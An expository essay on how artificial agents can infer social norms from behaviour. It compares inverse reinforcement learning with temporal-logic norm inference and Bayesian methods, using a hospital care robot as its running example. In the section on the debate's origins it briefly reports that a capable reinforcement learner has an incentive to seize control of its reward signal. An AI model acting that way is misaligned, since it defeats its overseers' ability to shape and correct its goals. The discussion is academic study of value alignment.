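# Learning norms from observed behaviour and the specification of morally relevant features

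## Norms, states and features

A norm is a standard under which some behaviour is required, permitted or forbidden in a community. For example, people may be required to wait their turn, leave other people's letters alone and ask before touching things. An artificial agent that works among people needs some understanding of their norms. People can tell it some of them, and it can also try to infer them from what people do. However, it can only infer norms that its description of the world lets it express, and a person or program has to supply that description before learning starts.

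A care robot that helps to wash and lift patients on a hospital ward has to learn when it may touch them. Suppose it is given no rule, only recordings of nurses touching some patients and holding back from others. A human viewer would soon suspect that the difference is whether the patient agreed. The robot can learn this only if the recordings capture agreement in some form. If they contain only the positions of bodies, the time of day and the patient's heart rate, the robot will learn whatever correlates with agreement, perhaps that nurses touch patients whose eyes are open. At a minimum, it must be able to detect that the patient spoke and that the words meant yes. It probably also needs to detect that the yes was about this touch and not yesterday's, and that it came from someone in a position to give it.

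### The ward as a decision process

The nurse is the demonstrator, the agent who supplies the behaviour. The robot is the learner, the agent that infers something from it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the demonstrator an "expert", which is slightly misleading here because a nurse who handles patients roughly is also a demonstrator.

Most work on both rewards and norms models the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) defines an MDP by six components, and a toy version of the ward has all of them. Each state in the finite set *S* records where the nurse stands (door or bedside), whether the patient is awake, and what the patient is saying (yes, no or nothing). This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, though a few, such as a sleeping patient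 saying yes, never occur. The finite set of actions *A* consists of approach, ask, touch and wait. A transition function *P*(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, asking a patient who is awake might bring a yes with probability 0.7, a no with 0.2 and silence with 0.1. The initial state could have the nurse at the door and the patient awake and silent.

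The last two ingredients are the reward function *R*(s, a, s′), which gives a number to each transition, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In the model, the agent maximises the discounted sum Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for a transition at time step 2 adds 0.81 to the sum.

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions. A trajectory from the ward might begin with the nurse at the door and the patient awake and silent. The nurse approaches. At the bedside, the patient is silent, and she asks. The patient says yes, she touches, and the patient is silent again. A policy is the rule that gives the action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. For example, this nurse's policy might be to touch 95 times in 100 when she is at the bedside and hears a yes. The robot observes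 only the trajectories the policy produces, never the policy itself.

In a *Markov* process, what comes next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In the standard definition, the reward meets the same condition. This makes planning much simpler, because the best action then depends only on the current state. But it also means that a policy can't respond to any history the state leaves out, as the toy ward shows. Suppose the patient says no and the nurse waits one step. The state is now "bedside, awake, silent", exactly as it was before she asked. A policy over these twelve states treats the two moments the same way, although a decent nurse would not. Kasenberg and colleagues built their main experiment around a similar problem, in which a patient gives consent and later withdraws it.

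### Features, propositions and the labelling function

A feature is a measurable property of a state or action from which a reward is computed. Formally it is a function φ that assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action: the distance in centimetres between the nurse's hand and the patient's arm, say, or the minutes since the last wash. Researchers commonly write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

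R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

On the ward, φ₁ could be 1 when the nurse washes the patient and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ could be 1 when she touches a patient who did not say yes just beforehand. Weights of +1 and −5 would describe a nurse who values washing and strongly avoids touching without agreement. Once the reward has this form, the learner only has to find the weights, because the features are "given", as Arora and Doshi put it.

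Logical norms are built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state. The ward has four: *awake*, *saysYes*, *saysNo* and *touched*. The labelling function *L* maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it, so *L*(bedside, awake, yes) = {*awake*, *saysYes*}. Touching is an action by the nurse, and the twelve states don't record it, so they can't determine whether *touched* is true. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) handle this in a small simulated world with a cleaning robot by giving each action a proposition that is true whenever that action was the robot's last one. The same method works for the ward if each state also records the nurse's last action.

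Features and propositions come from different research traditions, but a proposition is a feature with two possible values. For any proposition p, define φₚ(s) = 1 if p belongs to *L*(s), and 0 if it does not. This conversion loses no information, but turning a numerical feature into a proposition does, because somebody has to choose a cut-off. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning world, the state contains an amount of dirt and a battery level, and the designers made *roomClean* true exactly when dirt = 0 and *batteryDead* true exactly when battery = 0. One unit of dirt and five units therefore count the same under any norm about clean rooms.

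Whether a trajectory satisfies a logical norm depends only on its sequence of labels, so two trajectories with the same sequence satisfy the same norms. Four propositions can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 kinds of state, however rich the ward is. In the example, none of the propositions describes where the nurse stands, so the robot cannot infer a norm about knocking at the door, even if every nurse in every recording knocks. Similarly, a reward computed from features cannot differ where all the feature values are the same.

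A person usually writes the labelling function, and does so afresh for each environment. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) write in *RM-VLM* that the labelling function for reward machines, which are finite-state machines that issue rewards as events occur in a certain order, "must be manually engineered for each environment". They add that it often reads the simulator's internal state, which a robot working from camera images may not have.

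A labelling function is easy to write for a toy world. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use an office laid out as a 12 × 9 grid, where the function returns "coffee" when the agent steps onto the coffee machine's square. On a real ward, *saysYes* would need a program that decides whether speech, nods and perhaps a held-out arm amount to agreement, and the program would sometimes be wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues point out that most methods for learning reward machines assume a labelling function that makes no mistakes, and that errors in detecting events lead to learning the wrong machine.

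Instead of relying on a human author, Parac, Ardon and colleagues have a language model propose the propositions and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, decide which of them hold in each picture. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lists the same range of origins for features: experts design them, algorithms learn them from data, or language models generate them. But according to the same paper, the usual approach to learning rewards still assumes that the relevant features are available before the robot is deployed.

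### Two inference problems

In these terms, the two ways of learning from the nurses look very similar. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. In norm inference, it infers an explicit rule written in a logical language. Kasenberg and colleagues chose the name "norm inference" because "norm learning" also covers learning from verbal instruction.

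| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Norm inference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An MDP without its reward function; a set of trajectories; in most versions, a set of features | An MDP, with or without its reward function; a set of trajectories; propositions and a labelling function; a logical language |
| Output | A reward function | A formula in that language |
| What counts as explaining the behaviour | The behaviour is close to optimal for the reward function | The behaviour is close to that of an agent trying to satisfy the formula |

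The logical language in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". **G** means "now and at every later step", **X** means "at the next step", **F** means "now or at some later step", and p **U** q means that p holds until q does. A norm for the toy ward could read

**G**((**X** *touched*) → *saysYes*)

or in words: at every step, if the nurse's next move is to touch the patient, the patient is saying yes now. IRL might explain the same recordings by the weights +1 and −5 from above. The two outputs are not quite equivalent. An agent that maximises the weighted sum will touch without agreement as soon as some other term makes it worth more than 5, whereas the formula contains no such exchange rate, and how to weigh a violation against other goals is a separate decision.

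Both IRL and norm inference need some ground beyond fit to the data for preferring one explanation to another. If the reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour is optimal, including the nurses', so the zero reward fits any set of recordings. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell, who published an early IRL algorithm in 2000, with first noticing this. The exact counterpart in norm inference is the formula "always true", which every trajectory satisfies.

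IRL algorithms differ in the further criteria they use to choose a reward function. Ng and Russell's algorithm maximises the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best one. Kasenberg and Scheutz look for a short formula to which the demonstrator's trajectories conform much better than random behaviour would. They measure conformity with a violation cost, the discounted minimum number of time steps that one must ignore for the sequence to satisfy the norm. Their learner needs the transition probabilities for the comparison with random behaviour, to calculate how often a nurse who picked her actions at random would comply by accident.

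### How the debate began

The proposal that prompted this comparison was about values in general. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) considered how a very capable system might come to act on human values. It argued that writing the values down by hand may not be practical, and that even encoding the law literally would be unsatisfactory, because lawmakers assume that the people who apply it already share certain background values. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where the system receives rewards as it acts, gives a capable agent an incentive to seize control of the reward signal. The paper suggested that IRL "may offer a viable approach".

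In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell gave the everyday example of a domestic robot that sees its owner get up and go through a noisy routine with brown beans and hot water, and should learn that people value coffee in the morning. He hoped that a machine could learn most human values from behaviour in this way. In a short essay for Edge, he acknowledged that people are inconsistent and weak-willed and that their values vary from place to place.

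Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, replied that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone is inadequate for learning norms. People judge an act by the intention and reasons behind it, the norms in play and what the agent would have done otherwise, none of which a record of behaviour shows. In one of their examples, calling a nurse and rushing over to hold someone's hand are different behaviours, yet both can fulfil the norm of attending to a person in pain. They also argued that IRL cannot capture norms that depend on the past unless the state already includes the relevant history. They proposed a hybrid in which the agent maximises reward only within the limits set by explicitly stated norms.

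A year later, Kasenberg and colleagues directly compared norm inference with IRL. They claimed that standard IRL cannot represent some norm-governed behaviour, and that norm inference can often approximate a demonstrator well even when the demonstrator is driven by a reward function rather than a norm. Under the heading "What about propositions?", they raised the objection that their own method relies on someone having supplied propositions for the morally relevant signals.

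The benchmark *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can learn arbitrary, community-specific norms from observed behaviour and apply them in new situations. Developers of language models mostly use demonstrations for direct imitation and train reward models on people's comparisons between answers, but researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) infer a reward from example answers and then train a model on it. Adding this step after ordinary imitation training raised the model's win rate against its original version from 79.0% to 85.8%. The researchers themselves chose the eight features of an answer on which the reward depends, including its length and its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

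## Telling a norm from a habit, a preference or a physical limit

Suppose the recordings from the ward also show a side door that nobody uses. The staff may have a norm against using it, in which case the robot shouldn't use it either. But the door may also be locked, or lead nowhere useful. A robot that turned every regularity like this into a rule would soon have hardly any permitted actions left.

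### What makes a regularity a norm

Cristina Bicchieri (2017), in *Diagnosing Norms*, sorts shared patterns of behaviour by people's reasons for following them. A preference, in her sense, is what a person would choose all things considered, which can differ from what they like. For example, someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. A preference is conditional if it depends on what other people do or approve of. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do.

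On her definition, a rule is a social norm if people prefer to follow it on condition that they believe both that most people in their reference network follow it and that most people in that network believe they ought to. The reference network is the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to the choice. For a nurse at the side door, that is probably the other staff and not the visitors.

Take away one or both conditions and the pattern is something else. People carry umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do, so this is a custom. A fashion for high heels depends on what others wear, but nobody reproaches a woman in flat shoes, so Bicchieri calls it a descriptive norm. Someone who follows a moral rule acts on her own conviction, even when everyone around her breaks it. Applied to the side door, the distinctions come out like this:

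| Why nobody uses the door | Would a nurse try it if she believed that her colleagues used it and nobody minded? | What happens when someone tries it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit: it is locked | She might, but she would fail | The door stays shut |
| Custom: it leads away from everything the staff need | No, she has no use for it | Nobody reacts |
| Descriptive norm: staff copy one another, assuming the others know the best way | Yes | Nobody objects |
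| Moral rule: it opens on a room where families sit with dying relatives | No, she would still think it wrong | She may feel guilty even if nobody objects |
| Social norm: staff expect one another to keep out | Yes | Colleagues may disapprove |

Recordings in which nobody touches the door fit all five rows. Bicchieri argued more generally in an earlier chapter, *The Rules We Live By* (2006), that one can't infer a prohibition from the absence of a behaviour without also finding out what people believe and expect. Her remedy is the question in the middle column. A researcher can ask it directly or, better, change people's expectations and see whether their behaviour changes, for example by telling one group how earlier participants behaved and telling a control group nothing. A robot that only watches can do neither, so it has to wait for an event that fits some rows but not others.

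A norm can also exist where nobody visibly complies with it. The 2006 chapter recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their leaking roofs at night so that neighbours could not offer help, which would have to be repaid. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. Someone counting acts of reciprocity among the Ik would have found very few, even though the norm of reciprocity explains why they repaired their roofs at night.

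Bicchieri treats sanctions as optional. Some people comply only because they fear punishment or hope for approval, while others need only believe that people expect them to comply. *NormGym* defines norms more narrowly, making observable sanctions part of the definition and distinguishing norms from physical constraints and the agent's own goals. In its simulated communities, an agent can always make a forbidden move, and a visible sanction follows. This definition excludes norms that nobody enforces, but it selects the cases where someone who can only observe has the best chance of recognising a norm.

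### What compliance, violations and sanctions are worth

An observer can see people comply with a norm, violate it, and react to a violation. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much each observation should change the observer's belief that the norm exists. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that there is a norm against using the side door and that there is no norm. In this example, with invented numbers, it gives the norm a prior probability of 0.1, and each person who comes by uses the door with probability 0.2 if there is no norm and 0.02 if there is one.

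The calculation is easiest in odds. The prior odds are 0.1 to 0.9, or 0.11. Each person who walks past multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.80 = 1.225, because walking past is slightly more likely if there is a norm. Ten people multiply them by about 7.6, which gives odds of 0.85 and a probability of about 46%.

Then somebody goes through the door and a colleague scolds her. If the chance of a scolding is 0.5 with a norm and 0.01 without one, the whole event has probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 with a norm and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 without one. Seeing it multiplies the odds of a norm by 5, to 4.2, which raises the probability to about 81%.

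This factor of 5 combines two large, opposing effects. Going through the door is evidence against a norm and would, on its own, cut the probability from 46% to about 8%. The scolding then multiplies the odds by 50, as much as nineteen more people walking past would. If a colleague had watched and said nothing, the probability would have ended near 4%. So a violation is useful mainly because other people may react to it.

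Compliance is evidence of a norm only to the extent that people would otherwise have done what the norm forbids. If the door leads to a broom cupboard that only 2 people in 100 would want to enter, walking past is equally likely with or without a norm, and the probability of a norm stays at 10% however many people do it. If the alternative to a norm is a locked door, ten people walking past lower the probability slightly, to about 8%, because people occasionally break a norm but can't go through a locked door. But if the door is a short cut that half the staff would otherwise take, the same ten people raise the probability to about 99%. The robot therefore needs a reasonable estimate of what people would do without the norm, which the recordings don't provide.

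### Bayesian norm identification

Before 2016, programs for identifying norms in multi-agent systems mostly relied on one kind of evidence each. Savarimuthu and colleagues looked for situations in which agents sanction one another, while Oren and Meneguzzi looked for states that agents always avoid or always reach. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combined the two.

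In their model, agents travel through a graph of nodes, and a norm restricts their route, for example by forbidding a node or requiring one node to come directly after another. The learner tracks the odds of each candidate norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms. Using odds avoids adding up probabilities over all hypotheses. That sum is valid only if the hypotheses exclude one another, and norms often don't. Suppose node a leads to b and c, and both lead to d. For someone travelling from a to d, "don't go to b after a" and "go to c after a" have the same effect, so observing such trips can't distinguish them.

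Each observed trip changes the odds in two ways, the first of which depends on the route. The model assumes that an agent picks at random among the routes to its goal, but that with some probability, called the compliance rate, it first excludes those that break the norm. With a compliance rate of 0.99 and a norm against b, an agent goes through c with probability 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, compared with 0.5 if there is no norm. One trip through c therefore roughly doubles the odds of the norm, and one trip through b divides them by 100.

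The second concerns sanctions. In the experiments, other agents noticed a violation with probability 0.99 and then punished it with probability 0.99. They also punished one another for private reasons with probability 0.01 at each step. A punishment right after the visit to b therefore multiplies the odds by about 98, which almost cancels the drop caused by the trip itself. If the learner instead assumes a compliance rate of 0.7, the violation is less surprising, and the trip and the punishment together multiply the odds by about 29. This fits the experiments, where sanctions made more difference when agents broke the norms more often.

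The tests used a random graph of 35 nodes, and the learner obeyed the eighteen likeliest candidate norms. Precision is the percentage of its own plans that complied with the real norms. Recall is the percentage of the truly compliant plans that it still allowed itself. Cranefield and colleagues report these averages after 20 observations, as precision / recall:

| Probability of violation | Bayesian method | Learning from sanctions | Learning from avoided states |
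|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The older methods inferred norms so readily that they ruled out nearly everything the agent was permitted to do. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the experimenters wrote the real norms in the language that method uses. Even in the Bayesian method's best result, about a third of its plans broke a norm.

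### Tempting paths not taken

The calculation for routes is a simple case of constraint inference. The observer knows or assumes what the demonstrator wants, predicts what she would do without constraints, and looks for a prohibition that explains why she did something else. Say the side door would save a nurse forty steps on the way to the pharmacy, and that every ten steps saved multiply the odds of her choosing the shorter route by e (about 2.7). She would then take the long way with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018, if the side door were allowed, and with probability 1 if it were prohibited. Seeing her take the long way once therefore multiplies the odds of a prohibition by about 56. If the two routes were equally long, seeing her avoid the side door once would only double those odds.

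Scobee and Sastry (2019) and Malik and colleagues (2021) brought the idea into inverse reinforcement learning. *NormGym* describes this line of work as inferring hidden constraints from experts who abide by them. Because the experts always comply, it is hard to tell norms from their look-alikes. A locked door rules out a short route just as a norm against using it would, and if demonstrators never try the handle, there are no violations or sanctions to distinguish the two. To infer a norm, the learner needs to know separately that the door opens.

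### Inferring norms that a population shares

With several demonstrators, the learner can also separate norms from personal preferences. One nurse's dislike of a cold stairwell can explain why she avoids the door, but not why ten nurses do. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) use this distinction in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward function. Their learner assumes that all the other agents pursue their own rewards while complying with one common set of norms, which it has to discover.

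They tested it in a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents gain reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A prohibition pairs a type of action with a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is polluted, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps. They generated 68 candidate norms by combining predicates and numerical thresholds. For each candidate, the learner computes how valuable every action would be to an agent that obeyed the norm, and assumes that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. An action that would have low value under a candidate norm is therefore evidence against that norm when an agent takes it.

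The learner watched three experienced agents who followed five of the 68 norms. After 300 steps it had accepted, with at least 95% confidence, an average of 83% of the real norms. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine spurious ones. With a single norm in force, the share of accepted norms that were real fell to 6%.

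Some of the spurious norms came from behaviour that only looked like norm-following. For example, the learner inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the cleaners never let it get that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner also underestimated a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4, because it treated those failures as evidence against the norm.

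Precision is also low partly because the learner, to keep the calculation manageable, updates its belief in each candidate as if that candidate were the only norm. The same behaviour then raises its belief in both a rule about a river that is 30% dirty and a rule about one that is 40% dirty, and accepting one rule doesn't make the other less likely. No agent in these experiments sanctioned another, so the learner also lacked the kind of evidence that had the most effect in the side-door example.

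A norm that a learner infers by mistake can also become a real one. In a further experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no established norms. Each tried out candidate norms, the others took its behaviour as evidence, and the group converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. Similarly, a custom among people can become a social norm over time. Bicchieri gives white wedding dresses as an example of change between the two.

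In 2026 *NormGym* extended the problem to language models. The methods above handle exceptions poorly. If staff run through the side door during a fire alarm and nobody objects, the simple calculation counts each of them as strong evidence against the norm. To address this, Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proposes an algorithm that extracts the reasons that suspend a norm in a given context and the further reasons that reinstate it.

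### How people do it

People seem to weigh the same kinds of evidence. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 American adults two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy, who can either ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing.

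Some groups judged how likely the norm was to begin with, or how likely each action would be depending on whether the person wanted to do it and whether the norm existed. Tan and Ong used these answers to set up several Bayesian models. They then compared the models' predictions with the answers of another group (49 people for the tray story), who saw what Bailey and Casey did and then judged how likely the norm and the desires were.

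Participants thought the tray norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. The side-door calculation shows the same pattern. The three main models, which differ in how norms and desires produce actions, all predicted the answers closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The correlation for a model with norms but no desires was only 0.38. When people infer a norm from behaviour, they apparently also consider what the person wanted.

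It is much less clear which model is right. Participants' assumptions favoured a model in which norms influence actions both directly and by changing what people want. Yet in the tray story this model predicted their final judgements worst of the three, and no better than a model with desires alone. Tan and Ong suspect that people differ in their intuitive theories of norms. In the littering story the same model did better than one in which norms work only through desires, which predicted too strong a belief in the norm after someone had littered. Both norms were familiar, so the study shows how people revise their belief in a norm they know, but provides little evidence about how they discover a new one.

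Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds can infer a social norm from a single action, a tendency they call "promiscuous normativity". With the numbers from the side-door example, a learner who sees one person walk past would need a prior of about 45% for a norm to think one more likely than not. So children who infer a norm this readily either expect norms nearly everywhere or assume that adults seldom do things without a reason. According to Tan and Ong, Nichols and colleagues (2016) used models of Bayesian rule learning to explain why people tend to learn moral rules about acts rather than outcomes.

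### From what people do to what they ought to do

Even a perfect record of behaviour shows only what people do, which may be wrong. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with ShopWorld, a toy model of a shop that sells a single trinket. The agent has 50 dollars, and the trinket costs 30 and is worth 60 to the agent. The agent can buy the trinket or take it without paying, with a small probability of being caught and receiving a penalty of 100.

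Leaving aside a small penalty for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket is worth 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the probability of getting caught, so stealing is worth more than buying whenever p is below 0.3. With p at 0.05, stealing is worth 55, and an ordinary reinforcement learner will soon learn to steal. An inverse reinforcement learner trained on the thief's demonstrations will then learn to steal as well.

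Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for any attempt to learn morality by observation. They object to IRL in particular because its opacity makes it hard to correct afterwards, for instance by talking to it. The thief weighs the penalty against the value of the trinket. A Bayesian norm learner that saw the thief get caught could instead treat the penalty as a sanction, and so as evidence of a norm that the thief was breaking. But it too would find no norm in a shop where everybody steals and nobody minds.

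Widespread compliance also doesn't show that people approve. Bicchieri cites survey figures for women aged 15 to 49 in Sudan in 2006, when 89% had undergone female genital cutting but only 24% supported it. One possible explanation is pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately reject a norm but each believes that the others support it. Another is that the women knew one another's views but other people forced them to comply. The surveys asked about attitudes but not expectations, so they couldn't show which explanation was right. A learner that observed only behaviour would lack even the data on attitudes.

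Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, concludes that norm learners need moral guard rails. A system that learns its norms only from data may arrive at true moral beliefs, but only by luck, because it could just as easily have learned the opposite from different data. His example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users and called feminism a "cult" within hours of its release. He wants the system to start from a few very abstract moral principles, such as not harming others, and to check what it learns against them. Conventions about business suits would not rest on these principles and could change with the evidence.

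Olson also proposes a test. The system first learns from ordinary examples and then from a second set that reverses the verdicts, so that hitting people with a bat becomes acceptable. The second set should change the system's judgements about conventions but not those about harm. He describes the test but does not run it on any system.

The reply to the is-ought objection is that learning a community's norm is different from endorsing it. If the staff of a ward disapprove of people using the side door, their disapproval is a fact about them, and behaviour can be evidence for it as for any other fact. Olson himself draws the distinction. A system can use a hateful post to help answer "what does this population think should be done?" and disregard the same post when it judges for itself what should be done.

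Oldenburg and Tan's model keeps the two apart mathematically. For a single norm, the agent's reward for an action becomes

R′ = R − P · C · v

where R is the ordinary reward, P is the agent's belief that the norm exists, C is how much it minds violating the norm, and v is 1 if the action is a violation and 0 otherwise. At the side door, with P = 0.81 and C = 10, going through costs the robot 8.1. If its designers set C to zero, it believes in the norm exactly as much as before and walks through anyway.

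I think this reply succeeds against the claim that norms can't be learned from behaviour at all.

It leaves open where C should come from. Watching people cannot settle that, because the robot would already need to know which of their norms it should obey. Olson's principles are one answer, but somebody has to choose them too. He concedes that building a system this way may only give its programmers' word a higher status than everyone else's, but argues that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook.

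## Norm inference as a search for a rule

Oldenburg and Tan's learner chose among 68 candidate norms that they had generated in advance. Kasenberg and Scheutz's program instead builds its own candidates by combining the given propositions with the operators of linear temporal logic (LTL). It can therefore find norms that nobody thought to list, but it has a far larger space to search.

### From a formula to a violation cost

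Each of the four temporal operators suits a familiar kind of norm. The sign ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Norm | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| **G**, always | Never use the side door | **G** ¬*sideDoor* |
| **X**, next | When the alarm sounds, leave at the next step | **G**(*alarm* → **X** *leave*) |
| **F**, eventually | Sign the register at some point | **F** *signed* |
| **U**, until | Stay outside until you have knocked | ¬*inside* **U** *knocked* |

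The LTL "until" is stricter than the everyday word because it requires the second event to happen. A visitor who never knocks violates the last formula even if she never goes in. Operators can also be nested. For instance, **GF** p means that at every point in time, p holds then or later, so it keeps recurring forever.

To check behaviour against a formula, Kasenberg and Scheutz translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a machine with finitely many states. At each time step, it reads the set of propositions that are true and moves to a state determined by that set and its current state. The automaton for the knocking norm needs three states. It starts in *waiting* and stays there until something relevant happens. A knock moves it to *done*, going inside without a knock moves it to *broken*, and it never leaves either of these states. LTL formulas describe endless sequences,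 which have no last step at which to check the result, so the automaton accepts a sequence if it visits certain states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. Here it has to visit *done* infinitely often, so it also rejects a sequence that keeps it in *waiting* forever.

The program then runs the automaton alongside the Markov decision process (MDP). Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a state of the automaton. If an action leads from s to s′ with some probability, it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state the automaton moves to from q when it reads the labels of s′.

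Suppose two nurses are standing silently at the door, and one of them knocked a minute ago. Their ordinary state may be the same, but their pairs are (door, *done*) and (door, *waiting*), so a policy over pairs can treat them differently. The product stores only the history needed to apply the norm. Three automaton states at most triple the number of states, whereas a state space that recorded everything each nurse has done would grow without limit. Kasenberg and colleagues can express their norm about consent that a patient later withdraws in the same way.

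A simple verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" would treat an agent that slips once like one that never complies, which is why the method uses a violation cost. Suppose the norm is "always p", and p is false at time steps 1 and 3, counting from 0, and true at every other step. To satisfy the norm, one has to ignore those two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the violation cost is

0.9¹ + 0.9³ = 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629

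If p were never true, the cost would reach its maximum, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The measure depends on how long a violation lasts and how early it comes, but not on how much harm it does. So touching a patient against her will for one step has a lower cost than leaving a door open for two steps, starting at the same moment.

The program also needs the expected violation cost of a whole policy. For this, it adds a choice to every step of the product MDP: either the automaton reads the new labels, or the agent pays 1 and the automaton stays where it is. The expected cost V then satisfies

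V(s, q) = Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′)}

where π gives the probability of each action. Pairs from which the automaton can no longer reach acceptance have the maximum cost. Without this condition, it would never be worth paying to ignore a step, and every policy would cost 0.

For the norm "always p", an agent whose random actions make p false half the time has an expected cost V of 5, which the equation confirms. When p is false, letting the automaton read the step would violate the norm permanently, at a cost of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while ignoring the step costs 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. When p is true, the cost is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Since the two cases are equally likely, V is the average of 5.5 and 4.5, which is 5.

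### Why random behaviour is the baseline

A formula's score for fit is the demonstrator's violation cost minus that of an agent that picks its actions at random, so lower is better. In the example, the score is 1.629 − 5 = −3.371. The formula "always true" scores 0 because neither agent can violate it, so it scores worse than any norm that the demonstrator follows better than the random agent does.

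The baseline also handles one of the cases in the side-door example that only look like norms. If the door is locked, and the MDP represents this correctly, a random agent can't get through it either, so "never use the side door" scores 0 as well. But the baseline doesn't separate norms from goals, because a nurse who takes the shortest route to the pharmacy when she is in a hurry also behaves very differently from a random agent.

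The other objective is length, which Kasenberg and Scheutz measure as the number of symbols in the formula. They do not weight length against fit, so each run ends with a set of Pareto-efficient formulas, meaning that for each one the run found no other formula that was both shorter and a better fit. The search uses genetic programming. It starts with a population of 100 formulas, recombines and mutates them for 50 generations, and keeps the better ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz repeated each search 20 times and considered only formulas that begin with **G**.

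### What happened and what the demonstrator was trying to do

Kasenberg and Scheutz offer two ways to calculate the demonstrator's cost from finite recordings. The state-based version uses only the states the demonstrator passed through. It finds the lowest-cost set of steps to ignore and assumes that the demonstrator acted at random after the recording ended. This assumption is probably false, but it avoids crediting her with compliance that nobody observed.

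The action-based version also uses the demonstrator's choices. It records which actions she took in each pair (s, q) and constructs a policy that picks at random among those actions, or among all available actions where there are no observations. It then calculates the policy's expected violation cost, so a demonstrator who does the right thing but has bad luck still scores well.

They tested the difference in SlimChance, a world with one good state and one bad state. The action *try* leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and the only other action always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator's norm was "always good", so it chose *try* at every step, but it reached the good state in only one of three recordings.

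The program found the true norm in 2 of 20 runs when it used states alone. In the other 18 it returned "always false", which nobody can satisfy. The two formulas scored practically the same because almost every step in the recordings violates both. It found the true norm in all 20 runs when it used actions. Always trying produces the good state with a probability of 1% per step, compared with 0.5% for acting at random, and the action-based score reflects this difference.

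"Found" here means the norm was on the final list. In five of the action-based runs, the list also contained "at every step, good now or good next", which fits about twice as well as the true norm (−0.94 against −0.46). This is probably because each visit to the good state then satisfies the condition at two steps instead of one. The true norm stayed on the list because it is shorter. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the choice between the two norms to the system's designers.

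Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had objected to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the grounds that people judge an act partly by its intention. The action-based version partly addresses this objection, but it infers the intention from the transition probabilities, so it assumes that the demonstrator knew them.

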